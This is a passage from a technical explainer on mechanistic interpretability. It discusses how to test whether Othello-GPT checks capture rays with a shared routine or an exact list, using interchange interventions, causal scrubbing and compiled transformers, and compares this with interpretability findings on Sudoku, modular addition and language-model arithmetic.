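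This is good evidence for a common structure, but it doesn't favour a shared routine for checking rays. A rotation preserves whatever mechanism is there, including a list of 960 separate checks. If anything, the low similarity before rotation suggests that the model learned the same solution twice. A neuron that detects C5-D5-E5 from the Othello directions would not normally respond to the same ray in Iago's directions, unless earlier layers had converted both into a common format. Researchers could test this by removing the neurons that detect a ray in Othello and checking whether the model still detects it in Iago. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so the results may vary between training runs.

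### Withholding rays from training

Withholding certain capture rays from training would test more directly for a shared routine, but no such experiment on Othello seems to have been published. Li and colleagues removed the C5 openings, but the games they kept should still contain every kind of capture.

The closest experiment is in chess. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a model trained without any position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as a board with three white queens. These positions made up less than half a percent of the original data. The model receives the board directly instead of a list of moves. It chose a legal move every time on ordinary test positions, 97.2% of the time on boards with too many pieces of one type, and 97.6% of the time on boards where one player had two bishops on the same colour of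 square. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it chose a legal move 90.2% of the time.

The model clearly handles combinations absent from its training. But its training included queens, bishops and knights moving from all over the board, so a separate check for each piece on each square would also transfer to a board with three queens. A test equivalent to withholding a ray would remove from training every position in which, for example, a bishop could move from one particular square in one direction.

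Researchers could withhold certain captures from an Othello model's training by continuing the game with a different move and skipping the training penalty at that position, so that the model gets no signal about whether the withheld move is legal. If they only forbade the captures, the model would see many positions in which the move should be legal but is never played, and would learn to treat the move as illegal. They should withhold captures of every length in one direction from a given square, because a single neuron can test a whole direction and might handle a missing length after learning from the others.

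The test would need boards where only the withheld ray makes the move legal. The mirror images of the withheld rays, which the model would have trained on, are a good comparison. A model that uses a shared routine should recognise legal moves in both groups about equally well, while one that uses an exact list should rate moves that depend on the withheld rays about as low as illegal ones.

A model that relies on heuristics might also give the withheld move some probability, for instance because the square is next to an opposing disc. To rule this out, the researchers could change only the disc at the far end of the ray, so that the capture fails. A model that had extended the rule would stop predicting the move, while one that relied on neighbouring discs would barely change its prediction.

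## Testing a whole algorithm by swapping intermediate values

An experiment that withholds rays requires training a new model, but researchers can test a complete hypothesis on the existing Othello-GPT. They write the hypothesis as an algorithm with named intermediate values and check whether anything inside the network behaves like those values. This approach is based on causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues use to define when a network implements an algorithm.

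### How a swap test works

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard example in which a network receives two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm first works out $M_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $M_2$, whether the second does, then answers "yes" if $M_1=M_2$. Researchers draw this algorithm as a graph, with arrows from the objects to $M_1$ and $M_2$ and from those to the answer. They also pick a part of the network that might hold $M_1$.

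They then run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy the value of that part from the source run into the base run. Suppose both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source, so the answer for both inputs is "yes". Copying $M_1$ from the source into the base changes the algorithm's answer to "no". If the chosen part of the network holds $M_1$, the network's answer should also change to "no", although neither input gives that answer by itself.

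The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of $N$ such swaps in which the network $\mathcal N$ and the algorithm $\mathcal A$ agree:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\mathcal N\big(b_i;\,h\leftarrow h(s_i)\big)=\mathcal A\big(b_i;\,v\leftarrow v(s_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs, $v$ is the algorithm's variable and $h$ is the part of the network that should hold it. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

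Because a network may spread one variable over many neurons, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the space of activations instead of a few neurons. If $x_b$ and $x_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, the swap is

$$x'=x_b+P(x_s-x_b),$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. Gradient descent adjusts the directions until the outputs after a swap match the algorithm's, while the network itself stays frozen. Researchers then measure the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

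In earlier versions of the method, researchers had to choose for themselves which variables to pair with which parts of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since researchers could miss existing structure by testing the wrong pairings.

Causal scrubbing, a related method, tests which values researchers can replace without changing the output. If part of the network carries only the information that the first pair matches, its value from any other input with a matching first pair should work equally well. Researchers make such replacements throughout the network, using values from random inputs for any part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left something out. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies this method to a small language model that continues repeated text and to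 a model that checks whether parentheses balance. For Othello-GPT, scrubbing would be the better test of whether a list of ray checks is complete, because it would also disrupt any mechanism missing from the list.

### A design for capture rays

Nobody seems to have published a swap test of Othello's capture rule, so the test described here is a proposal and its outcomes are predictions. Cao and colleagues studied rule violations in Othello-GPT but left causal tests to future work.

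The candidate algorithm has one variable for each square $s$ and direction $d$, which is true if a capture ray of any length runs that way:

$$D(s,d)=\bigvee_{n=1}^{6}\text{Ray}(s,d,n)$$

$$\text{Legal}(s)=\big[B(s)=\text{empty}\big]\wedge\bigvee_d D(s,d)$$

G1 is near the bottom left corner, so only three directions from it have room for a capture: up the column, right along the row, and diagonally up to the right. The four games below cover every combination of the column ray G1-F1-E1 and the diagonal ray G1-F2-E3. Each stops with Black to move and the row to the right of G1 empty.

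| Game | Moves | Column ray | Diagonal ray | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | E3, D3, C6, F2, E2, D6 | No | Yes | Legal |
| Neither | E3, D3, C6, F2, E2, F3 | No | No | Illegal |
| Both | E3, D3, C6, F2, E2, F1, E1, D6 | Yes | Yes | Legal |
| Column only | E3, D3, C6, F2, E2, F1, E1, F3 | Yes | No | Legal |

Suppose "diagonal only" is the base and "neither" is the source. White's last move in the source, F3, captures E3, so the diagonal from G1 no longer ends at a black disc. In the base, Black has eight legal moves: C2, C3, C4, C5, C7, E6, G1 and G2. If researchers copy only the value of $D(\text{G1},\text{diagonal})$, G1 should become illegal, and the ideal probability of each remaining move should rise from 1/8 to 1/7.

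D2 and G4 are legal moves in the source but not in the base. If either becomes likely after the swap, the researchers have copied more of the source's board than the one ray. This test is narrower than editing a single disc, because changing the owner of E3 would also break the rays C3-D3-E3 and C5-D4-E3.

| Base | Source | Copied rays | G1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | Neither | Diagonal | Illegal |
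| Diagonal only | Column only | Diagonal | Illegal |
| Both | Neither | Diagonal | Legal |
| Both | Neither | Diagonal and column | Illegal |
| Neither | Diagonal only | Diagonal | Legal |

When two rays are present, removing one should make no difference because the other still makes the move legal. The swap from "column only" into "diagonal only" is the most informative in the table. G1 is legal in both games, so a part of the network that records only "G1 is legal" would have the same value in each, and copying it would change nothing. Copying a part that records the diagonal ray would make the model treat G1 as illegal.

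Another possibility is that the part records only who owns E3. To rule this out, researchers could use the two-move game E3, D3 as the source. E3 is black there, as in "diagonal only", but F2 is empty, so there is no ray. Copying the part's value should make G1 illegal if the part records the ray, but leave G1 legal if it records only the owner of E3.

### Scoring the swaps

Othello-GPT's output is a set of legal moves rather than one answer, so the test needs a cutoff, such as counting a move as legal if its probability is above 1%. With that cutoff, G1 counts as illegal only if it loses nearly all its probability. In the ray-specific ablations in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, most moves kept more than a tenth of their probability and would typically still count as legal.

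The accuracy score also depends on which pairs of games are used. Two random games usually agree about any particular ray, so copying the value from one to the other should change nothing. If nine in ten pairs agree, a swap that has no effect scores 90%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where the algorithm predicts a change.

Researchers also need to make the swap before the network combines the rays. If each pattern neuron adds directly to G1's score, the residual stream after that layer contains only the sum, and the separate values exist only in the neurons' activations. Since the known pattern neurons for legal moves are in layers 4 to 6, researchers may have to copy values in several layers at once. If they searched only the residual stream and found nothing, that would be weak evidence against the algorithm.

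### What the three hypotheses predict

Passing the test would count mainly against the hypothesis that the network relies on fallible cues. If it did, no part of the network would hold only the value of one ray. Copying some of the evidence would shift G1's score by an amount that depended on the other discs, so the swap would work on some boards and fail on others, especially those with misleading combinations of discs.

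A shared routine and an exact list would both pass this test, because both compute whether each direction on the board contains a capture ray, so telling them apart takes further tests. Researchers could choose which activation directions to swap using only rays that trap one disc, then try the same swap on longer rays, such as G1-F2-E3-D4. If the network has a separate check for every length, the swap would miss the checks for the longer rays. If one mechanism handles every length in a board direction, the swap should still work. That mechanism could be a shared routine, but it could also be a single neuron that tests one direction from one square.

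A test across squares would therefore be more informative. If the model processes all rays with the same mechanism and in a common format, researchers who have located the values for 50 squares should be able to predict where to find those for the other ten. If it uses an exact list of separate checks, the location of one square's checks need not help them find another's. But a common format would not prove that the mechanism is shared, since separate checks could write their results in the same format.

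### When the map does the work

The main objection to causal abstraction is that the method for finding a variable can create the match. Sutter and colleagues proved, in the theorem mentioned earlier, that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if researchers are allowed to transform the activations with any reversible function before the swap. The main conditions are that the activations keep all the information about the input, each layer can produce every possible output, and the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

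The reason is similar to why powerful probes are a problem. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, run the candidate algorithm itself and output activations that produce the required answer. In Othello-GPT, such a map could read the board from the residual stream, check the diagonal from G1 and adjust G1's score. The test would then succeed even if the network never represented that diagonal.

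This also happens in practice. With rotations, accuracy on the task with two pairs fell in the network's third layer, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the network held the variables. Non-linear maps even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Only the two larger models learned to do this, yet non-linear maps matched the candidate algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training.

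The capture-ray test therefore needs a random network as a control. Researchers should fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT and attribute any accuracy they get from that copy to the map.

### Limiting the maps and testing new cases

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest of those language models, linear maps became more accurate during training as the model itself improved, while the most complicated maps scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. A linear map will miss any variable that a network stores in a non-linear form.

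This restriction is better justified for Othello-GPT than for most networks. Linear probes can recover the board state from its activations, and linear edits to those activations change its moves to fit the edited board. Its MLP neurons also write to the residual stream linearly, so the results of any ray checks they perform are added linearly too.

Another reply is to test whether the match holds for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear map using one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues judge explanations by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For Othello, new games are a weak test because random games resemble one another. Testing on longer rays and on boards that no game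 can reach would be stronger.

### Simple maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that limiting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. If one direction in the network separates two kinds of input and an unrelated direction changes the output, a map that combines them can make the first direction seem to control the output.

Let $a$ be the position along the separating direction and $b$ the position along the one that changes the output, with the two at right angles. Researchers swap the combination $u=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and leave $v=(a-b)/\sqrt2$ as it was. With subscripts for base and source, the new value of $b$ is

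$$b'=\frac{b_b+b_s+a_s-a_b}{2}.$$

Suppose $b$ is the same in both runs, while $a$ is $+1$ in the base and $-1$ in the source. The swap then lowers $b$ by 1, even if the network never uses $a$ to compute $b$. A linear map can also enlarge this effect by stretching the two directions.

In one experiment, the researchers used this method to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a language model preferred a singular or a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English would follow such a rule. In another, they looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, that represents whether the last digits produce a carry in two-digit addition. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations, but a rotation combined with a linear map of just two coordinates seemed to succeed.

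Two checks suggested that the model did not use the variable the researchers had found. First, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two could line up for a variable that a model uses. Second, removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. The researchers caution that other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal.

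Othello-GPT probably meets both conditions for this illusion. Some direction must raise G1's score, because the final output map uses one to compute that score. If a probe can also distinguish games with the diagonal ray from games without it, a linear map might combine the probe's direction with the one that raises the score. That map could even pass the swap from "column only" into "diagonal only", where G1 starts with a similar score in both games and only the diagonal differs.

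The game with both rays helps detect a map that simply lowers G1's score, because such a map should lower it there too, even though the column ray keeps the move legal. Researchers should also remove the directions they have found and check that the network gets worse at recognising G1 as legal when only the diagonal makes it legal.

Even a genuine match between a network and an algorithm under interventions may not show where the network stores each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes such a match from the stronger claim that each variable has its own block in the network. Showing that a network performs a list of separate ray checks requires the stronger claim. Finding directions for one ray at a time would not establish that claim, because the directions for different rays might overlap.

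### Transformers with a known algorithm

Researchers can check the method on a network whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in a language called RASP. The compiler turns operations on a single position into MLP layers, and operations that gather information from other positions into attention heads.

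The compiler first represents the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each step separately, assigns the steps to layers so that each comes after the steps it depends on, and assembles the weights. Every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. One example program calculates what share of the symbols so far are "x". Its residual stream has 14 numbers, with 12 for the input, one for whether the current symbol is "x", and one for the running share.

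When a network runs a known program, researchers can check whether a swap test gives the correct answer. The test should succeed for the program's own variables and fail for a rival algorithm that gives the same outputs through different steps. If the test also succeeds for the rival under some type of map, success with that type of map on Othello-GPT would be weak evidence that the model uses the tested algorithm.

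Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on Othello-GPT. Lindner and colleagues made theirs more realistic by compressing the variables into fewer dimensions, which forces some of them to overlap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a collection of 86 RASP programs with more realistic transformers, which were trained so that interventions on them have the same effects as on the compiled originals.

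### Has anyone built an Othello transformer by hand?

No one appears to have published a hand-written or compiled transformer that predicts legal Othello moves from a list of moves. The closest work is *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), in which the language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every weight of ten game-playing networks from the games' rules. Claude could run code and solve small games exhaustively, but it used no training to set the weights.

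On a 4×4 Othello board, the resulting network played perfectly from all 53,651 unfinished positions that can arise, including 8,264 where the player must pass. It needed 2,537 stored exceptions to always choose the best move. The 8×8 version has too many positions to check completely, so Garrido Merchán tested it by playing sampled games.

The building blocks of these networks are enough for an exact list of ray checks. An "and" over $k$ yes-or-no inputs is a single neuron that adds them up, subtracts $k-1$ and replaces negative results with zero. The check for one of the rays from G1 would be

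$$\max\big(0,\ [\text{G1 empty}]+[\text{F2 theirs}]+[\text{E3 mine}]-2\big),$$

which is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If $c$ is the number of checks for G1 that succeed, $1-\max(0,1-c)$ is 1 when at least one does.

But these networks receive the board as input and make a strategic choice, while Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the moves. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) comes closer to the problem of tracking state from a sequence of actions. It gives a program for a transformer that handles action sequences in STRIPS, a planning language in which each action has fixed preconditions and effects. Whether a fact is true therefore depends only on the most recent action that changed it. This approach would not be enough for Othello, because the discs a move flips depend on the board.

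Researchers could still calibrate the capture-ray test without solving that problem, by building networks that are given the correct board and only have to decide which moves are legal. One network could receive the whole board as a single vector and use 960 separate checks, as an exact list would. A second could use a shared routine, with the 64 squares entered as separate positions so that the same weights process each square. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later compiler that supports loops, which could step outward along each ray. A third network could add up enough imperfect cues to be right on nearly every board. Running the same swaps on all three would show whether the test can distinguish them before anyone relies on its result for Othello-GPT.

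## What was found in Sudoku, modular addition and arithmetic

Researchers believe they have worked out the mechanism of a few other trained networks. These cases show what evidence convinced them and, in the oldest case, how well later research has supported their conclusion.

### Sudoku

In Sudoku, a player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. Each training example lists the clues and then the steps of a solving program, including its wrong guesses. The trained model completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

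The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream, as others had done for Othello. They read the stream at the end of the clues, before the model places its first digit.

| What the probes read | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in each cell | 81 | 80% |
| Which digits could still go in each cell | 729 | 100% |
| Which digits each row, column and box already contains | 243 | 100% |

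A digit can go in an empty cell if its row, column and box all lack it, so the last two kinds of probe read closely related information. The probe directions suggest that the model stores this information by row, column and box. Suppose the direction for "a 3 could go in this cell" were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the row, column and box. The directions for two cells would then have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells shared only a row, and 2/3 if they shared a row and a box. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and almost zero for cells that share nothing.

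The rules of the two games explain why Othello-GPT's board representation is organised by square. In Sudoku, a digit's position within a row doesn't matter, so a model can discard it and still judge every placement. In Othello, captures depend on the order of the discs along a line, so knowing only that row C contains one of the player's own discs is almost no help in working out which moves are legal.

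Sudoku is also easier to track because a clue never changes. An attention head can detect whether row 3 contains a 7 by looking for any of nine possible symbols in the list. The clues have no equivalent of Othello's flips, so the study provides little evidence about how a network could compute who owns each disc.

To test whether the model uses what the probes read, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the stream in 300 puzzles so that the digit the model was about to place appeared to be already in its row, column and box. At layer 4, the edit lowered that placement's score by about 25 points, from an average of 17, and changed the model's top choice in more than 99% of cases.

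This is weaker evidence than it looks. The same edit at layer 0 also lowered the score by 14 points, even though the model has not yet built a stable record of rows, columns and boxes at that layer. The model's output directions for placements are also organised by row, column and box, so the edit may lower the score directly rather than by changing the model's reasoning about the puzzle. The study reports no comparison with edits in random directions.

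The tests on individual components are more convincing. Many attention heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. They lower the scores of digits already there and raise the scores of missing ones. When the researchers replaced three of these heads with their average output, the scores of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 points in each head's region but fell slightly in a comparable region elsewhere.

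The last layer picks out naked singles, which are cells with only one possible digit. By then, the correct digit already ranks first for its cell in 98.8% of naked singles. The last MLP contains 91 neurons that respond when a particular cell has one candidate left, and each of the 81 cells has at least one such neuron. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell almost equally, which puts the cell ahead of other cells without changing which digit ranks first within it.

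Kniazev and Fijalkow then took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and removed the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The probability of that placement fell by 59 percentage points, while the score of the other naked single rose slightly. When Singh and colleagues removed the neurons for one ray in Othello-GPT, the probability of the move fell by only about 6 percentage points, although other rays may have kept some of the moves legal.

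The Sudoku model has a separate naked-single detector for each cell, as an exact list would, rather than a shared routine. It is less clear whether the detectors are exact, because the researchers chose them by average activation and report no error rate comparable to the F1 scores for Othello's pattern neurons. The circuit covers only naked singles, not harder deductions or guesses.

### Adding numbers on a circle

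The best-known recovered algorithm comes from work on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. The model received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

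According to their analysis, the network places each number on several circles and adds angles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The main network they studied used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It combines the two inputs with the identities

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

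and gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to a weighted version of

$$\sum_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Take 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. On the circle with $k=14$, the number 70 sits 76/113 of the way round, because $14\times70=980$ leaves a remainder of 76. By the same calculation, 60 sits 49/113 of the way round. The first identity gives

$$(-0.468)(-0.914)-(-0.884)(0.405)=0.786,$$

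which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn. That is where 17 sits on this circle.

One circle isn't enough to pick the answer reliably. On this one, 25 is right next to 17, so 25 scores 0.998 while 17 scores 1. The other circles separate them, and with equal weights the scores from all five add up to 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

Periodic patterns in the weights had suggested this algorithm, but the strongest evidence came from replacing or removing parts of the network. The table shows the loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct answer less probability. Assigning equal probability to every answer would give a loss of 4.73.

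| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten sine and cosine directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The network did better when it kept only what the algorithm needs, and worse than guessing without it.

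Nanda and colleagues also used this explanation to study training, by measuring how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five frequencies the final network uses. They found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, which accuracy alone had not shown because performance on new pairs was still poor. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes grokking as the setting that demonstrates this kind of measurement most completely.

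### The Clock, the Pizza and what came after

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can solve the same task another way. They called the method above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza appeared in a network with fixed attention weights, which could only average its two inputs.

The midpoint between two numbers on a circle lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends only on their sum. The network can therefore read off the sum without multiplying anything. On one circle, the two methods give each answer these scores:

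$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Both scores are highest at the correct answer. But when $a$ and $b$ sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so its direction is hard to read and the Pizza's extra factor is close to zero. Zhong and colleagues could therefore test for this factor by checking whether a network's score for the correct answer depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$.

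When the fixed-attention network was restricted to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. Different circles have different opposite pairs, so each can compensate for the others' failures.

Othello researchers could use the same approach. Two models that always accept the same moves may still score them differently, for example if changing irrelevant discs lowers one model's confidence.

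Zhong and colleagues had confirmed what the Pizza's MLP does by running it on every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) set out to explain how the MLP's neurons do it.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the claim that the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms, and treats them as versions of one. In this account, each neuron responds when the answer falls within a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. The network finds the answer by combining many such groups. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers.

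In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared 703 networks with one hidden layer and also examined models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc as in the Pizza network, and the neurons' activity also depended on the difference between $a$ and $b$. The researchers conclude that a pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

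The finding that the network uses circles still holds, but part of the original account of how it combines them is probably wrong. Nanda and colleagues' replacement tests couldn't distinguish the original formula from the alternative, because both contain the same cosine of $a+b-c$. Even when a network is small enough to test on every input, a formula can fit its output well without establishing the intermediate steps.

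In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how noisy signals can combine into a reliable answer, a result relevant to Othello's fallible cues. They trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron used one frequency and gave a noisy signal about the answer. The neurons at each frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancelled and the group could reliably identify the correct sum. He and colleagues prove that this arrangement cancels the errors, and describe it as a kind of majority vote.

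A researcher who tested those neurons one at a time might have concluded that the network relies on cues that are sometimes wrong. Researchers could make the same mistake with Othello-GPT's neuron L1N421 by studying it without the components that correct it.

### Heuristics and trigonometry in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that large language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. The study tested four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

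"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" identified the components that matter by copying activations from one prompt into another and measuring how the answer's probability changed. When the activations of all other components were replaced with their averages, the remaining circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to compute the answers.

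Many of these neurons have narrow numerical triggers. One fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, those numbers include the correct answer, 158, but also many wrong ones. Other neurons with different triggers also raise the score of 158, which gives it the highest total. The researchers' program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

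The match between neurons and heuristics was fairly loose. A neuron counted as following a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60%, while the best Othello pattern neurons had F1 scores above 0.99. The heuristics also leave part of the calculation unexplained, because a neuron can respond to answers between 150 and 180 only if it or an earlier part of the network has estimated the answer.

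*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes how that earlier step works. It reports that language models represent numbers on helices, which combine a position along a line with positions around circles. In one model, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum $a+b$ from those for $a$ and $b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer. At some layers, a formula with nine parameters fitted the model's activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that all three models they studied use the Clock.

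These findings need not conflict. Nikankin and colleagues classified individual neurons by the prompts that activate them, whereas the helix study looked for structure across the whole activation vector. A neuron that responds to a position along the helix would activate for a range of answers, and one that responds to a position on a circle with a period of ten would activate for a particular last digit. Both would look like heuristics with narrow triggers. Nikankin and colleagues also regard earlier findings of wave-like number features as part of a more complex mechanism.

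They do disagree about whether the result should be called an algorithm. The evidence for the Clock is also weaker than the evidence for helices. A Pizza would also produce a representation of $a+b$, so finding that representation doesn't show how the model computed the sum. Researchers would need to check, as in the small networks, whether the representation's strength depends on the difference between the inputs.

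### Replacing a network's encodings with symbols

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether networks store information as combinations of symbols. They describe an input as a set of fillers, such as words or numbers, in roles, such as "subject" or "second number". With a vector $f_i$ for each filler and $r_i$ for its role, their formula for the network's encoding is

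$$E\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ convert the result to the network's format. Researchers use tensor product probes to look for the same kind of structure in Othello-GPT, with squares as roles and their contents as fillers.

The researchers choose the roles, fit the vectors to the network's activations, and feed the formula's output into the network in place of its own encodings. They tried this on ten small recurrent networks that read a list one letter at a time and had learned to reverse it. With the formula's encodings, every network gave the correct output at least 99.98% of the time. A version of the formula that ignored letter order failed.

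They also tested GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They replaced its encodings of the task input at every layer, leaving only the fixed instructions unchanged. With the best set of roles, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, and the largest drop was in arithmetic.

Editing one part of the formula inside the model usually changed the answer correctly. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

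A formula could pass these tests by using a separate code for every combination of filler and role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain combinations and then tested it on inputs that contained them. It clearly beat their baseline on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The evidence for reusable symbols is therefore weakest in arithmetic, the task closest to the dispute between heuristics and trigonometry.

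The formula describes how a network stores a problem. McCoy and colleagues explicitly leave open how the network computes that encoding. A model could store "3 in the second position" symbolically and still add with heuristics.

The formula sometimes worked better than the encodings it replaced. The researchers trained a second network to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's encoding of the final full stop. This network reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real encodings in the model's middle layer and 96% from the formula's versions. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's symbolic structure is real but noisy.

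### How the Othello evidence compares

| Evidence | Modular addition | Sudoku | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with only the explained parts | Better than the full network | No published test | No published test |
| Effect of removing the explained parts | Worse than guessing | A naked single loses 59 points of probability | A move loses about 6 points when its ray's neurons go |
| Coverage | Every possible input | Naked singles in all 81 cells | Near-exact detectors for 81% of usable ray patterns |
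| Path from input to output | Traced, with later revisions | Mostly traced for naked singles | Captures largely untraced |
| Accuracy of single detectors | Noisy, but errors cancel | No error rate reported | F1 above 0.99 for 610 neurons |

The strongest evidence for the explanation of how a network does modular addition came from removing everything the explanation doesn't cover and checking that the network still works. No one has run this test on Othello-GPT. The model's size doesn't prevent it, because Nikankin and colleagues ran a version of the test on much larger models.

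The Othello evidence is stronger in other respects. Researchers have measured how often the Othello model's pattern neurons are right, which the Sudoku study did not do. They have also tested board edits on thousands of positions, including ones that no game can reach. But even if the explained parts of the model passed a test on their own, that test would need to include boards chosen to expose rare failures, because Othello has far too many positions to check them all.

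The names researchers give these mechanisms are a poor guide to how they differ. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe 81 separate cell detectors as part of an algorithm, while Lin and colleagues call a similar collection of near-exact ray detectors a bag of heuristics.
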